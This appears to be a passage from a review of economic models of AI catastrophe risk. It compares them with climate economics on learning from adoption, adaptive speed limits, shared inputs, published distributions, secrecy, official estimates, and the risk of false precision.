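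Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not it uses AI. If harms appear only in real use, adopting sooner reveals them sooner. Gans uses a two-period model to compare this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", which requires no adoption. In the example below, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period has a weight of 0.9, and laboratory work detects a real harm half the time. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

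| How society learns | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| By use, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% |
| By use, adoption irreversible | 69% | 42% |
| In the laboratory, adoption reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, adoption irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At a 28% chance of harm, AI's expected damage of 1.12 exceeds its benefit, so adoption isn't worthwhile without learning. If the planner can learn by using AI, some adoption is worthwhile even if adoption is irreversible. At a 20% chance of harm, by contrast, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious.

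Learning by use suits the harms that mainly concern Gans, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, because society can observe them and respond. Nobody could respond after extinction, so use is informative about that risk only if smaller failures help predict larger ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning. It studies a firm that may gain more from a technology than society does, or bear less of the harm. Its regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator has no reason to abandon this rule later. But the regulator needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous to set the cap.

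### Common inputs, published distributions and an official number

Gillingham and colleagues could run the same inputs through six climate models because all six calculated quantities such as warming in 2100. Models of AI catastrophe have fewer outputs in common, since Jones calculates the share of GDP to spend on safety and Gan calculates how productive safety research must be. To make a similar comparison, modellers would first need common definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, evidence, endpoint and assumptions about deployment are clear. Modellers would also need to agree on a range for how well safety spending works, because Jones's result depends on how well it works.

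Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who expected the field to need several models, as climate science does. Models that give different damage estimates may still rank safety measures in the same order, which can be enough for a decision. But agreement is weak evidence if the models share assumptions. Heal and Millner point out that even climate models are not statistically independent, so combining their results takes subjective judgement. Models of AI catastrophe also have no track record, so they cannot be weighted by past accuracy as weather models can.

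The climate-economics practice of publishing full distributions is easier to copy. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, and in almost every case the estimated damage became more uncertain as they assumed more capable AI. They also tested how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty and found that none dominated, so better research on any one factor would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

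AI modellers have a reason for secrecy that climate modellers lack, because a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. Many of the workshop's experts favoured publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Some thought a model's structure was often safer and more useful to share than its parameter values. But if modellers withheld those values, outsiders could not repeat the kind of test that Ackerman and colleagues ran on PAGE, because that test relied on Hope's published parameter ranges.

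Setting an official number is the hardest climate practice to transfer to AI. A tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one price can cover every tonne. A unit of computing power might run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model, so a single price would make little sense. A government could instead publish standard inputs, such as a value of life, a discount rate and a range of probabilities for one precisely defined catastrophe. Agencies would then at least use compatible assumptions, which US agencies did not do for carbon before 2010.

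The workshop's experts generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should trigger revisions, and that scheduled revisions alone would not be enough. A fixed schedule is still useful as a minimum, because officials can't avoid a revision by denying that anything has changed. Neither rule stops a government that doesn't want an estimate from dropping it, as the White House memo of May 2025 showed for carbon. Some experts also liked the idea of an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. AI developers would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

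### Whether models give guesses too much authority

Pindyck's complaint that complex climate models hide ignorance applies more strongly to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each estimate reflects one person's judgement. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with climate science, where researchers measure temperature and sea level and can often predict them with physical models. A modeller must know something about what could go wrong with AI before specifying a distribution of losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models may give "a false sense of accuracy" when evidence is sparse.

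The Australian Treasury lecture shows how this can happen. It reports that Jones's main case justifies spending more than 8% of GDP a year but omits that a third of his draws justify spending nothing. Correcting the apparent mismatch of units in his model would lower the best-guess figure to zero.

The lecture also defends such calculations. It argues that, although the probabilities are deeply uncertain, abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave society without a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss. Jackson and colleagues add that waiting for catastrophes to test the models would defeat their purpose. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the results of a controlled trial. Such a trial could improve a model of cyberattacks, but not one of extinction.

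The defence is strongest for errors of reasoning. Readers can find the mismatch in Jones's model because he published his equations, whereas an expert who answers "5%" gives them nothing to check. But the equations can't show whether the extinction risk is right. Readers can judge how much the recommended spending depends on that risk only if modellers show how the spending changes across the full range of experts' answers.
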